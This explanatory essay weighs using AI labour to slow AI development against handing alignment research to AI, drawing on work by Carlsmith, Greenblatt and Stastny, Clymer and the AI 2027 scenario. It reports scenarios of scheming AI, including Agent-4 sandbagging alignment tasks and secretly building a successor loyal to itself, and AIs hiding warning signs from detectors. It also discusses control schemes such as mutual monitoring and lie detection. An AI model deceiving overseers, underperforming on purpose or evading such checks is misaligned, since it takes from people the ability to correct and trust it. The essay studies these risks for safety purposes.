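# Using AI to delay AI development or handing alignment research to AI: the assumptions about time, difficulty and trust

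## The choice between delay and handoff

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including where nobody can check. No one can reliably do this for systems far more capable than people, and some researchers fear that companies will build such systems anyway and that humanity will lose control of them. People who share this fear disagree about how to use AI, which already does a growing share of research work. Some want to use it mainly to slow AI development, for instance by monitoring rival data centres. Others want AI systems to do the alignment research and eventually take over the whole problem.

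Both camps worry that AI capabilities will advance faster than safety work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes this worry with two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In the capability loop, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next generation. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely do safety work, which lets people use stronger systems safely. Safety work falls behind if AI labour drives the capability loop while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few.

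As a made-up example, suppose the next generation of AI would normally take two years to build, and human researchers would need the same two years to make it safe. If AI labour makes building eight times faster but doesn't speed up safety research, the new system will be ready in three months, with 21 months of safety work still to do. Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. Carlsmith treats the speed of the capability loop and where it would end as open questions.

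### Two uses for AI labour

Restraint, or delay, means slowing, stopping or steering AI development for the sake of safety. One developer can do it alone if it has lead time, which is how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), calls this "burning a lead". A developer can also drop out of the race. But a lead may be short, and a company that drops out leaves the others racing, so most of his essay concerns restraint by several companies or states together, through regulation or treaties. He thinks such a regime should include greenlighting, which means approving the next step of AI development once the developer has met agreed safety standards, because otherwise the regime could only block development.

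AI-enabled restraint is restraint that AI labour makes possible or easier. Banks already use software to monitor millions of card payments and flag unusual ones. An AI inspector could similarly monitor a data centre's records and flag any training run larger than the owner had agreed to, without disclosing anything else it read.

The other use is alignment research. An AI model can read ten thousand transcripts of another model and flag the ones in which that model cheated on its task. Labs already use AI for this kind of work.

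Carlsmith suspects that AI labour will contribute less to restraint than to research, because restraint is a political problem that depends on the decisions of people and institutions. If governments could impose a pause today but don't want to, better inspection tools won't make them want one. The tools might still help a government that wants an agreement but doubts it could detect violations.

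### From research assistant to handoff

Automated alignment research means AI systems doing alignment research, with or without people checking it. The transcript-reader is a small piece of it. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a more ambitious target in *Alignment MVP* (2022). He suggested that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves and could aim for a minimum viable product, the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does the job. The product would be an AI aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. Leike thought it would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would be faster and could try many ideas at once. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so someone who can't think of a good alignment proposal may still recognise the best of a hundred that a model has written.

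He also said the main drawback is that an AI that can do alignment work may speed up AI progress even more, because much alignment research looks like ordinary machine-learning research day to day. Leike replied that labs would very likely automate machine-learning research anyway.

In an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues for aiming at one because it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research and more. So if human researchers could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP, and they might manage the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. If people can't build an MVP, or an MVP couldn't solve the rest of the problem, Carlsmith thinks the remaining options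 are never building superintelligence or finding ways to enhance human researchers first, for example by emulating human brains on computers.

Handoff goes further. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny call it deference in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing "exogenous" risks (those from outside the developer's own systems, such as a reckless rival) and making strategic decisions, without humans checking the work first. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly, for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe and good.

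A lab can have automated alignment research, and even an alignment MVP, without any handoff. For example, thousands of copies of an expert-level AI might run experiments day and night and choose what to try next, while a few dozen people read the results, rerun some of the experiments and can halt everything. These people don't hold up the research while it goes well, but its safety still depends partly on what they notice. The handoff happens when their reading no longer changes anything, which may be while all of them are still doing it. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, compares this to a kingdom ruled by a child. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is a better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

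How long the people in that lab stay useful depends on checkability, which is how reliably people can tell good work from bad without trusting whoever produced it. Anyone with the necessary computers can rerun an experiment, but a long conceptual argument about how a superintelligence would behave is much harder to check, and human experts already disagree about such arguments. When people can't check the work, they need to trust the AI's motives, relying on it to want to do the task as intended. That trust is most dangerous if the AI is scheming, which means hiding its real aims and behaving well in order to gain power later. Tests for scheming are less reliable when a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness.

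### The security factors and the sweet spot

Carlsmith's framework, set out in a March 2025 essay on the paths to safe superintelligence, covers both uses of AI labour. It defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful systems the developer has built so far, and its safety range as the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track both the frontier and the range, and to forecast where the next step would lead. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when that step would leave the range.

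He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. The comparison has only one explorer, whereas AI has many developers whose safety progress differs, and one developer's mistake can harm the others.

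AI labour could strengthen all three security factors, but AI that is good enough to do this may also be dangerous. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve these factors, if people manage to get that work out of them, but still have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions around them. Better precautions, which AI labour can help build, extend this range to more capable systems.

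The sweet spot matters for delay because the world may be able to pause only once, or only for a short time. A year's pause during the sweet spot would allow a year of work by very capable AI, while the same pause earlier would allow a year of mostly human work. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to slow down. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, since people would have practised coordinating and built some of the systems they need for it, and a plan to race ahead and stop only at the last moment deserves suspicion. The sweet spot may also last only weeks, or not exist at all, since AI able to help that much might already be able to take over.

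He calls the area beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. Full handoff as Greenblatt and Stastny define it belongs in that zone, because they use the term only for cases where people would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be badly misaligned. An alignment MVP could still fall within the sweet spot.

### Where delay and handoff overlap

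Delay and handoff can work together. Restraint gives researchers more time, which still matters when the researchers are AIs, as Carlsmith points out in his essay on restraint. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the AIs that receive a handoff to gain time themselves, by coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them and by arguing for policy. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) suggests that development might slow down within weeks of a handoff, because well-aligned AIs would find the pace frightening and could be better than people at negotiating a way out of it, though it also allows that development might become far faster.

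Plans to delay AI development often lead to handoff too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In a discussion of it, one of its writers said that after a very long period with systems of roughly human ability, people should mostly be handing off to AIs by the last stage.

The two uses can also conflict, because halting progress in AI capabilities also limits safety work to existing AI.

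So people mostly disagree about order, resources and fallbacks. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI could help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires, which would let AI-enabled restraint come first. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, are the clearest exception to the overlap. According to Carlsmith, as of early 2024 they wanted a global pause, then the enhancement of human intelligence, with alignment research left until smarter humans could do it.

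The dispute over resources began before AIs could do research well. In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) urged more alignment researchers to leave technical work for projects that would slow AI down, such as talking to AI developers about the risks or demonstrating alignment failures. They expected human-level AI in five to 15 years and thought alignment was very hard. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at an AI lab, answered that few people could make the case for AI risk well, so large-scale outreach would do more harm than good, and that the better ideas on the list were jobs for the labs' own safety teams. In 2022 the scarce resource was skilled people. Computing power and lead time are now scarce as well, and each month a lab spends preparing for a handoff leaves its AIs with a month less afterwards.

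The sharpest disagreement is about what to do when only one option is open. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer imagines a responsible company called Magma. Magma can replace its own researchers with AI, join its competitors in a long pause, or slow down alone until others overtake it. Clymer would take the pause if Magma could get it. Greenblatt and Stastny likewise call more time for safety work "highly preferable". But if the competitors refuse, Magma has to trust its AIs or give up its lead, and people who agree that a pause would be better may disagree about which to choose.

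### What the choice depends on

The time available depends on when AI starts to do most AI research, how fast takeoff is after that, and how far ahead the leader is. People can check much of what AI produces if they have years, but their checking becomes the bottleneck if they have only weeks.

The choice also depends on how hard alignment is, which Carlsmith treats as a fact of nature. If alignment is so hard that no alignment MVP could solve it, handing the problem over fails however careful the lab is. If it is fairly easy, a long delay gives up years of benefits for little added safety.

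Either choice also requires someone's motives to be good enough. Kokotajlo distinguishes handing off trust, where the AIs could ruin you if they chose to, from handing off decisions, where they in effect make the choices. His small example of handing off trust is a programmer who lets an AI write most of the code, knowing that the AI could have hidden security holes in it. Restraint by agreement instead requires competing companies or states to trust each other to keep their word. If an AI does the inspecting, they have to trust it as well.

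Last, some mistakes can be undone. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might hand decisions back, and that people should therefore keep their own institutions running. A reader objected that institutions can formally exist while the people in them lose the skill to take over again. The effects of restraint can also be hard to undo. Carlsmith worries that the organizations needed to enforce it worldwide would concentrate power, and people may die waiting for cures that safe superintelligence might have brought.

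Eight proposals, models and bodies of findings turn on these questions:

- Greenblatt and Stastny ask what a lab would need in order to hand off in a rush, when it can't buy more time.
- AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, has one ending in which the race goes on and another in which the leading company slows down, and takeoff speed governs how long anyone has to choose.
- A draft treaty from researchers at MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, a proposal that makes most sense if alignment is very hard.
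- AI-built verification tools could make agreements easier to police, provided each side can trust what the AI has built.
- The US–China deal in *AI 2040* depends on whether two rivals can rely on each other for more than a decade.
- Automated alignment research and AI-assisted coordination may become possible at different times, which bears on which one should get AI labour first.
- The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 timing model weighs the safety gained from each further year of waiting against the people who would die during it.
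- The behaviour of AI models in 2026, and the labs' own proposals for pacing development, bear on how much trust either the models or the labs have earned so far.

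## Rushed handoff and the argument from short timelines

In February 2026, Greenblatt and Stastny published a proposal with Redwood Research for a lab that expects a less careful rival to catch up within months and can't get more time. They think the lab's best available strategy is probably to hand everything over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. They leave the argument for this to another occasion and warn that a rushed handoff "poses huge risks". Most of their essay is about how to reduce those risks.

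### The lab's position

Greenblatt also co-wrote an alignment roadmap that AI Futures Project published as a supplement to *AI 2040*. In the main scenario, governments agree to slow down, but the roadmap covers Plan C, a worse situation with no such agreement and much less lead time. In Plan C, a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. Its leaders would make large sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they are still inclined to keep going and would take a large risk to win.

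The roadmap divides the company's path into four phases. The first is preparation, which lasts until AI roughly triples what the company's AI researchers can get done. In the second, AIs speed up safety work a great deal but may be capable enough to scheme, so the company works on precautions while getting as much safety research out of them as it can. The third is a pause that starts when the AIs are capable enough to take over the work, whether or not they can be trusted with it yet. The company uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. The fourth starts with the handoff, and the AIs get whatever lead is left.

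The roadmap places the pause late because a month's delay yields more safety work when the AIs are more capable, a reason Carlsmith also gives. It allows for an earlier pause if the company's precautions would fail before its AIs reached that level, or if its lead is unusually long. Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the company's models, they slow down when it does, so the delay barely reduces its lead.

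In every phase the company also uses AI labour to gain time. Its AIs might design inspection tools, or produce demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour that persuade a government to act. They might also do weapons research to lengthen their country's lead, which would be dangerous if the AIs hijacked the weapons. Even with all this, the roadmap describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

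### What the AIs would have to do

At the handoff, the lab gives its AIs a very broad instruction, such as working out how people can keep control of the future and then doing it. The AIs divide the work among copies of themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which they equate to a decade or two of human time. The AIs can still ask people for advice, but waiting for answers soon becomes too slow.

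They have several jobs to do at once:

- They have to stay corrigible, which means following the orders of a designated group of people, being honest with them, and not resisting when they want to change the AIs or shut them down.
- They have to align the next generation of AIs. They also have to improve abilities that commercial training may neglect, such as good judgement on questions where nobody finds out for years who was right.
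- They have to deal with outside risks, including a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile state or a terrorist with a bioweapon.
- They have to buy more time for all of this.
- They have to decide when to build something more capable than themselves.

The last decision, when to build a stronger successor, may be the hardest. The AIs may fail to align a successor they build too early, but a rival may overtake them if they wait too long. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that AIs might sometimes reduce the total risk by building a successor they can't be confident is aligned, because only a stronger system could stop a rival's system.

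The roadmap sketches four ways this could end well. The AIs might find a way to align very capable systems that takes little extra time or resources, and give it to competitors. If the method takes much more, competitors in a hurry won't use it, and the AIs would have to stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Sabotage could mean hacking a rival's project and, at the extreme, taking over the world on the company's behalf. Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep the long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth, but AIs that can do all this could also keep those decisions for themselves.

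### The basin and the tax

Greenblatt and Stastny don't think a lab has to make its first AIs perfect, which no lab could do in a few months. They hope for what they call a basin of good deference. AIs are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. A slightly flawed AI in the basin would find some of its own flaws and build a better successor, which would find more. Outside the basin, mistakes could accumulate from one generation to the next.

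The idea extends an older one, that an AI which accepts correction will help people make it more correctable. Greenblatt and Stastny's version also requires good judgement, since a willing AI with poor judgement could still build a scheming successor and trust it. They are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into. They guess that the judgement of a leading safety researcher would be good enough. Such researchers disagree about a great deal, but Greenblatt and Stastny think that someone with either Shah's or Kokotajlo's judgement would probably meet the standard.

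Staying in the basin takes extra work that a reckless rival can skip. Greenblatt and Stastny call this work a tax, and measure it against the work needed to make the AIs more capable. Suppose the AIs need two months of capabilities research to become strong enough to make everyone safe. A tax of 50% adds a month, which would use up a one-month lead. If safety takes ten times as much work as capabilities, which they consider possible, the tax adds 20 months. In this simplified case, the company needs a lead equal to the tax rate multiplied by the time for capabilities research, minus any extra time the AIs secure along the way.

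Greenblatt and Stastny expect the tax to fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful, because they think safety work depends more on thinking, and less on computing power for experiments, than capabilities work does. They guess that with about a month of lead, AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though they put a question mark after the figure.

The guess depends heavily on assuming a good start. The AIs must not be scheming, a problem the essay mostly assumes the lab has dealt with separately, and they must do honest, competent work on problems where nobody can check the answer. If a lab had a 50% chance of producing such AIs, and a bad start always led to disaster, the chance of success would be about 45%.

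Rushing also makes the handoff less likely to start well. The lab has to test how its AIs handle tasks that people can't check, on a scale too large to rehearse. It can't try out some of the most important actions, such as building a smarter AI or lobbying a government. Designing these tests takes human judgement, which AIs can't easily speed up before people have reason to trust them. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the testing to be "a huge mess" if the lab has only a few months, and much easier if it has a few years.

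### Why hand off to the weakest AIs that can do the job

Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off to AIs about as capable as top human experts rather than wait for smarter ones. They think smarter AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to catch scheming. Weaker AIs are easier to supervise during training, and they do less damage if somebody steals them or uses them to seize power. Training a stronger model is risky even if the company never means to trust it, because a company that found its best model scheming might deploy it anyway.

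Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the greater speed of smarter AIs is little reason to wait for them. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one stage of a process can't save more time than that stage takes. If people need four months to prepare the handoff, and the work afterwards would take people a year, AIs that work 20 times as fast would finish that work in 18 days, and AIs 500 times as fast would finish it in less than a day. The faster AIs would save about two and a half weeks out of four and a half months.

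That reply is much weaker if the work would take people decades. At 20 times human speed, 25 years of work takes 15 months, which is longer than any lead in Plan C. The first AIs could build faster successors, and Greenblatt and Stastny would let them decide whether to do so. But the lab would then be relying on stronger AIs within months, having tested only the first generation itself.

There might also be no weak AIs suitable for a handoff, because an AI may not be ready for one until it can learn from as little data as a top human expert can. An AI with that ability could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and might soon far surpass humans at almost everything. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident, and the possibility that it does makes handoff look "substantially less attractive" to them.

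### Decades of work in three months

How fast the AIs must be depends on how much work they have to do. In September 2026 a commentator on Greenblatt's work illustrated this with rough numbers. In this scenario, a rival is three months from a software-only singularity, a runaway in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips. To deal with the rival, the leading company needs much more powerful AI of its own, and making that safe requires advances in machine learning and philosophy that would take people 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, the AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people.

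The commentator thinks AIs could go that fast. They would think 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 AIs instead of 1,000 human researchers would speed up the work by a further factor of only 10 to 20, because each extra worker helps less than the one before. Working day and night would triple the speed again. Together, these factors give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000 times, which is three to 30 times what the job requires.

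That margin can easily disappear. The tripling for working day and night may already be included in the 50-fold speedup. Three months at 50 times human speed is 12.5 years, which fits the "decade or two" that Greenblatt and Stastny mention only if it isn't tripled again. Without the tripling, the total is 500 to 1,000, which just covers the largest workload. Greenblatt and Stastny also think that poor judgement on hard questions could slow the AIs by a factor of five, which would cut the total to between 100 and 200.

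The AIs won't have the full three months either. If the lab spends two of those months on training, testing and preparation, the AIs have one month left, and the speedup they need rises to between 300 and 1,500 times.

The calculation depends most on how well the AIs can divide the work. Faster thinking alone gives 12.5 years of work, half of the lowest workload estimate, so the extra workers have to supply the rest. A thousand researchers can run a thousand experiments at once if they have enough computers, but they can't work on the tenth step of an argument while the ninth is still missing. The speedups cover the workload if AIs can do most of it in parallel, but if the work is mainly a long chain of ideas, they may not cover even the low estimate, which is itself a guess.

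The speed estimates are a better argument against keeping people in the loop. The commentator guesses that if people must understand and approve the AIs' work, even with other AIs helping to check it, the work could go perhaps ten times as fast as it would with people alone. At that rate, the smallest workload would take two and a half years. A company can also wait too long to hand off the work. If its current AIs can no longer finish in time, it has to train stronger ones. That uses up more of its lead, so it then needs AIs that are stronger still.

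### Clymer's four arguments for trust

A lab that accepts all this still needs a reason to trust its AIs. Clymer has also written about how a lab like the imaginary Magma could justify giving AIs what he calls a deferred task. This is a piece of the remaining safety work, such as building an aligned successor or deciding whether the lab should hand off. He asks only whether the AIs would be safer than people who stayed in charge, since people also leak secrets and make mistakes.

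The AIs must be as capable as the people they replace, which a lab can test much as it tests job applicants. They must also behave as safely during the task as they did in the tests. Clymer expects this second condition to be harder to show and offers four arguments for it that a lab could combine.

One assumption is that the AIs are roughly aligned and will stay so until they finish. If they aren't faking good behaviour, and the lab has tested them on similar work, they are unlikely to change suddenly when the real task begins. No lab can test them in advance on a project that would take people years, so the AIs would have to extend the tests themselves as their tasks grew. Clymer compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds, but he thinks the AIs could study that question as well as people could.

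Another argument, which would apply even to AIs that want to misbehave, is that a lab could set its AIs to watch one another, so that no group could cheat without persuading many others to join in. Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for nearly a decade after much of the country, including most of the army, had come to hate him, because his opponents found it hard to act together. AIs may find coordination easier than the Romanians did, because copies of the same model can predict what the others will do. Clymer regards this mutual monitoring as a second layer of defence that will eventually fail.

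The third argument is that more research under human supervision wouldn't change the decision. While people still have control, the lab has AIs imitate its safety researchers and do several years' worth of their work on whether to hand off. If the AIs conclude that the lab should, people read samples of the logs, look for sabotage, and plant errors to test whether their methods catch them. If the imitation was faithful, the human researchers would have reached the same conclusion, only years later.

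Last, a lab might give its AIs reasons to behave. It could train AIs with different goals, reward them for reporting one another and limit their communication so they can't make deals. Clymer thinks this offers less assurance than the other three.

Critics asked Clymer what a lab should do when it catches an AI scheming. If the lab trains the AI until the warning signs disappear, it may only teach the AI to hide them. The lab would do better to discard the model, change the training method and use its detector only to judge the new model. After enough attempts, though, it may still produce a model that happens to fool the detector. Another reader pointed out that AIs can fail without deceit, just as a kind and honest musician put in charge of a national economy might ruin it for lack of skill.

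A company may also drift into a handoff without considering any of these arguments, while its staff still approve work they can no longer follow. The roadmap predicts something like this, with companies building more capable AI too quickly, keeping people nominally in charge for too long, and ending up dependent on their AIs without having decided to.

Greenblatt and Stastny think this is partly because handing off sounds more frightening than training a better model. A company that denies relying on its AIs can also deny that they need to be trustworthy enough to rely on. The two also think a company that lets AIs run its commercial research is already taking most of the risk, so it might as well get the benefit of having them work on safety too. That is a good reason to decide deliberately whether to hand off, although a company that considered the question carefully might decide against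 it.

### How soon AI could automate AI research

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains some of the most detailed recent forecasts. They concern the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The simplest forecasting method starts from *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* would be 20 with an automated coder. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the middle of 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. If *u* were 1.04 today, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give early 2030. The group also extrapolates from AI companies'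 revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods give similar dates.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group has since moved its dates slightly earlier. Comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario gives another estimate. If AI keeps advancing at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. A less certain colleague of Kokotajlo's gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

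An automated coder might not be ready for a handoff, which also requires good judgement about strategy and safety. AI Futures Project's later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to what a handoff needs. When the group published the update, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was less than two and a half years away, and that the forecasters' dates hadn't converged.

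All these dates are based on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. They are estimates of how much time there is if nobody slows down, so they can't be used to show that nobody will.

### Opposite conclusions from the same dates

People who expect powerful AI soon can argue for or against a handoff. Some say that only a handoff is quick enough, because international agreements take years and AI will be automating its own development before they are in place. Others say that a lab with a few months to prepare can't check its AIs properly, and that handing the future to unchecked AIs is reckless. Both arguments need a further premise.

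The argument for handoff depends on the premise that no useful delay is achievable. A treaty may well take too long, but a company with a lead can slow down alone, and a government can restrain the companies on its own territory. If the lead is only a few months, three more months would matter a great deal. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years away, and that alignment is probably solvable with enough time but won't get that time on the current path. He concluded that the United States and China should agree to slow down. In the scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, they act fast enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, though the scenario doesn't prove that governments can move so quickly. Kokotajlo's position shows that someone can expect superintelligence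 very soon and still prefer delay.

Whether handoff is reckless depends on how risky the alternative is, so the argument against it needs a premise about scheming. Let *s* be the chance that the AIs get a bad start, because they are scheming or not good enough. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the lab doesn't hand off. Assume that a bad start always ends in catastrophe and that a good start does so 10% of the time, in line with Greenblatt and Stastny's guess. The risk of handing off is then *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), and handing off is safer when *s* is less than (*r* − 0.1)/0.9.

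If not handing off carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, the lab should hand off as long as the chance of a bad start is below 44%. If not handing off carries a 20% risk, the limit is 11%. If it carries a 90% risk, the limit is 89%, and the lab should hand off even to AIs that will very probably betray it. Greenblatt and Stastny accept this conclusion for a lab with little enough time left, and call such a handoff a "hail mary".

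A lab could easily overestimate *r*, especially if it sees itself as the only responsible company and so has an interest in believing that the world is doomed without it. If it waits, its rival may suffer a setback, a government may step in, or the companies may agree to slow down after all. Handing off to scheming AIs in the first month loses more of these chances than doing so in the sixth. While it waits, the lab may also learn something about its AIs that changes *s*.

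A lab that is sure it must hand off by a certain date still has to choose when to do it. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest comparing how much more trustworthy another week of preparation would make the AIs with how much the AIs could do if they had that week instead. If the AIs can deal with the outside risks very quickly, the lab should spend nearly all its time on preparation. The lab will have to guess how quickly they can work, because it won't know until they start.

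### Political will and lead time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possible situations by how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and how much time that buys:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, and hands off quickly and perhaps clumsily.
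- In Plan D, the company does little, and a small team inside it works with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, almost nobody is trying, and the most useful thing to do is to create the will.

His estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E. Automated research could arrive in 2028 in any of these situations, which differ in who is willing to slow down and for how long they can. An earlier arrival still matters because it leaves less time to move the world from Plan E towards Plan A. Willingness to slow down and the time available for it change together from plan to plan, so readers can't tell from the estimates how much of the difference in risk comes from each.

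The best use of AI also depends on the time available. Greenblatt and Stastny would spend a short delay mostly at the highest level of capability that people can make reasonably safe. With ten years, they would also slow down on the way to that level, and still leave some of the time for the AIs to use after the handoff. With decades, they consider pausing immediately and looking for ways to enhance human researchers. Their case for a rushed handoff is therefore meant for people who have already failed to get a better option.

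Greenblatt thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. But Plan C assumes that the company in front is responsible, and it may not be. Greenblatt and Stastny describe a leader choosing between racing and cooperating. Racing gives the leader a 90% chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30% chance of AI takeover. Cooperating removes the takeover risk but lowers the leader's chance of building superintelligence to 20%. Even if the leader counts a takeover as a failure, racing still gives about a 60% chance of success, three times the chance from cooperating.

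A leader like that could ignore the AIs' advice to slow down and order them to go as fast as possible, which would waste much of the value of handing off to them. The company might not want the advice, because AIs with good judgement might tell its staff that it had been reckless. It could avoid that embarrassment by training the AIs to be less perceptive or less honest.

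## Takeoff speed in AI 2027's two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast about a company that catches its best AI misbehaving and may have only weeks to decide whether to keep using it. It is written as a month-by-month story with one beginning and two endings, and follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In the story, AI automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

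In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 by September 2027 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and its staff can barely follow the work. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at hard tasks. Where nobody could check its claims, the training rewarded it for seeming honest, whether or not it was. An older model finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Scans of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

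This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. In October, after a whistleblower goes to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### Three months after the vote

In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs go away. Agent-4, whose main job is to design its successor, secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is at work inside the company in November, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say December was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The AIs don't kill anyone until 2030. Before then, they design weapons and factories, advise politicians, and help negotiate an end to the arms race between the United States and China. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor.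 The agreement is a bargain between two misaligned AIs, which people mistake for a peace deal.

In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Weaker models search the copies' messages for lies, and researchers use those lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, who question the isolated copies and catch them contradicting one another. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and puts its AI labour into alignment. Its next model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned. In February, Safer-3 surpasses top human experts at nearly everything.

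In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee gets an aligned AI in about three months, roughly the time it takes the committee in the race ending to lose control. The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead. The US government restores the lead by shutting down the AI projects of five other American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. American and Chinese diplomats also discuss a mutual slowdown, but they reach no agreement because neither side trusts the means of checking the other.

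In the slowdown ending, three months are enough only because alignment turns out to be fairly easy once people can read the AI's reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this ending isn't a recommendation. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain and questions whether the company could shut Agent-4 down so easily. Training Safer-1 would have used up the whole of a one-month lead.

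### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecast in February. On the measures they could quantify, they estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They had predicted a score of 85% on a widely used coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping programmers when they wrote the scenario, which put that measure behind schedule too.

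At 65% of the pace, the one-year stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, or two years after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Kokotajlo's median estimate for this stretch was about one year at the time, and Lifland's was about two.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on its months-long study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts the real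 world five months *ahead* of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. According to the report, much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. The two gradings also measure different things, so AI can be behind schedule on public tests while being ahead of schedule in speeding up research inside one company.

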